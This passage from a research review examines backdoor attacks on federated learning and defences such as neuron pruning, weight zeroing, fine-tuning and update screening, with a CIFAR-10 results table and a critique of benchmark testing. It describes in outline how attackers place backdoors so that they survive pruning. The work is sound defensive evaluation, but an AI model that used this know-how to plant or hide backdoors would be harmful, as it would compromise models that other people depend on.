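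An attack on rarely updated neurons could therefore use some neurons that pruning removes and others that it keeps. Shi and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning against such an attack on a model that detects retinal disease. Attack success dropped sharply once more than 40% of the neurons were pruned, and faster than for a backdoor trained into the whole network. Pruning removed neurons that the backdoor relied on, so many of the model's redundant neurons must have had low activations on clean images, as activation pruning assumes.

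Clean accuracy also fell noticeably as pruning continued. Shi and colleagues attribute this to measuring activations on only one client's partial dataset, which made some neurons look dormant even though the model needed them for other clients' images. They left out fine-tuning because training on one client's data damaged the model even more.

This attack was not tested against federated neuron pruning, which combines reports from many clients. Combined reports should give a better pruning order than one client's data, although averaged rankings also put some specialised neurons too early. The attack still weakens a premise of the defence, but a different one from F3BA. The backdoor was roughly where the defender looked, but the defender lacked the data to remove it without losing much accuracy.

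Shi and colleagues didn't test whether zeroing extreme weights would stop their attack. It might, because one part of the attack strengthens the backdoor by raising the weights that the trigger acts through. But they also describe a faster version that uses only the fully connected layers, which Wu and colleagues' defence never examines. On a loan dataset, the normal version succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of four widely used federated learning platforms, and the faster one did only slightly worse.

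### An attacker with full information

The defenders' argument assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Hammer and Anvil*. Their attacker knows the server's algorithm and settings, and sees every honest client's update before submitting its own. They chose this worst case, reasoning that a defence that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones.

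They classify attacks by $\delta$, the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Defences that screen or limit updates work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates stand out, while defences that repair the model afterwards work best when $\delta$ is small, because a weak backdoor can be removed with little change to the model. If a server relies on one kind of defence, attacks still succeed over some range of $\delta$, and adding a second defence of the same kind doesn't eliminate that range.

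One of the combinations Fenaux and colleagues criticise is a 2020 defence they call Fine-tune & Prune, which matches the preprint by Wu and colleagues in its date and two of its steps. They argue that because fine-tuning and pruning both repair the model, an attacker can beat the pair by making its updates larger. They didn't run this attack, but they had already beaten a fine-tuning defence with one malicious client out of 20, reaching 87.5% attack success on CIFAR-10, and they expected that adding pruning wouldn't help.

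That expectation doesn't follow, because for pruning the location of the backdoor matters more than the size of the update. Fine-tuning changes weights gradually, so a stronger backdoor takes more training to remove. Pruning deletes a neuron completely, however large its weights are. A huge update that affects only dormant neurons is therefore as easy to prune as a small one, while a small update to active neurons can survive. The argument also leaves out the step that zeroes extreme weights, which targets backdoors that depend on large weights.

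Their positive result is more useful. They combined several screening methods with clipped super-fine-tuning. In this step, the server trains the global model on clean images, changing the learning rate on a set schedule and limiting the size of each update. They counted a defence as broken once the attack succeeded on at least half of the triggered images. The table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 the attacker needed to break each defence on CIFAR-10, with at most eight available.

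| Screening method | Malicious clients needed, screening alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME (clustering, clipping and noise) | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum (picks the most typical update) | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics (scores updates by three distances) | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
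| Norm-bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-Means (takes medians of group averages) | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Three of the combinations were never broken, although with Multi-Metrics the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the triggered images. All three also lowered clean accuracy by between five and ten points, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model with eight attackers. They were not broken on non-IID data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 either, where attack success was between 12.6% and 37.9%.

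The server needed 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training set and slightly less than an average client held. Wu and colleagues designed their method for servers that may lack such data. Fenaux and colleagues repaired the model by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether pruning with client reports could replace it. Combining screening with this pruning seems worth trying, because screening would limit how freely a malicious client could choose the backdoor's neurons during training. Screening would have to continue during federated fine-tuning, when the malicious clients know the mask.

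### How thoroughly researchers test against adaptive attackers

The lack of figures for the pruning-aware attack is part of a wider problem. In their federated backdoor benchmark *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for often testing a new defence against only a few attacks and a new attack against only a few defences. The papers also differ in the number of attackers, how often those attackers take part and how skewed the data are. The survey by Abad, Krček and colleagues showed that most defences have been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues used only those two datasets and Fashion-MNIST.

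Dao and colleagues also found errors in the code of published attacks that can make an attack look stronger than it is. Most attacks add the trigger after the program has normalised the image, although a real attacker can only alter the image itself. A3FL allowed triggered inputs to range from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and its success fell significantly after Dao and colleagues corrected this. The original experiments on Neurotoxin, one of the attacks that Fang and Chen ran against FedMV, used the same poisoned images for training and testing.

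The normalisation error matters for pruning because the argument for zeroing extreme weights assumes that normalised inputs can't be extreme. A trigger added after normalisation can be extreme, which gives an attack that uses ordinary weights an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Tests of adaptive attacks against this defence need to add the trigger before normalisation.

BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, but only one defence acts on the global model after the server has combined the updates. It names two examples of this type, which clip the model's weights and add noise, and neither prunes. BackFed's attacker controls 10% of the clients and doesn't know which aggregation method the server uses. This attacker is probably more realistic than the one in *Hammer and Anvil*, but with so little information it wouldn't know to avoid pruning, so even a good result in this benchmark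 would leave the pruning-aware attack untested.
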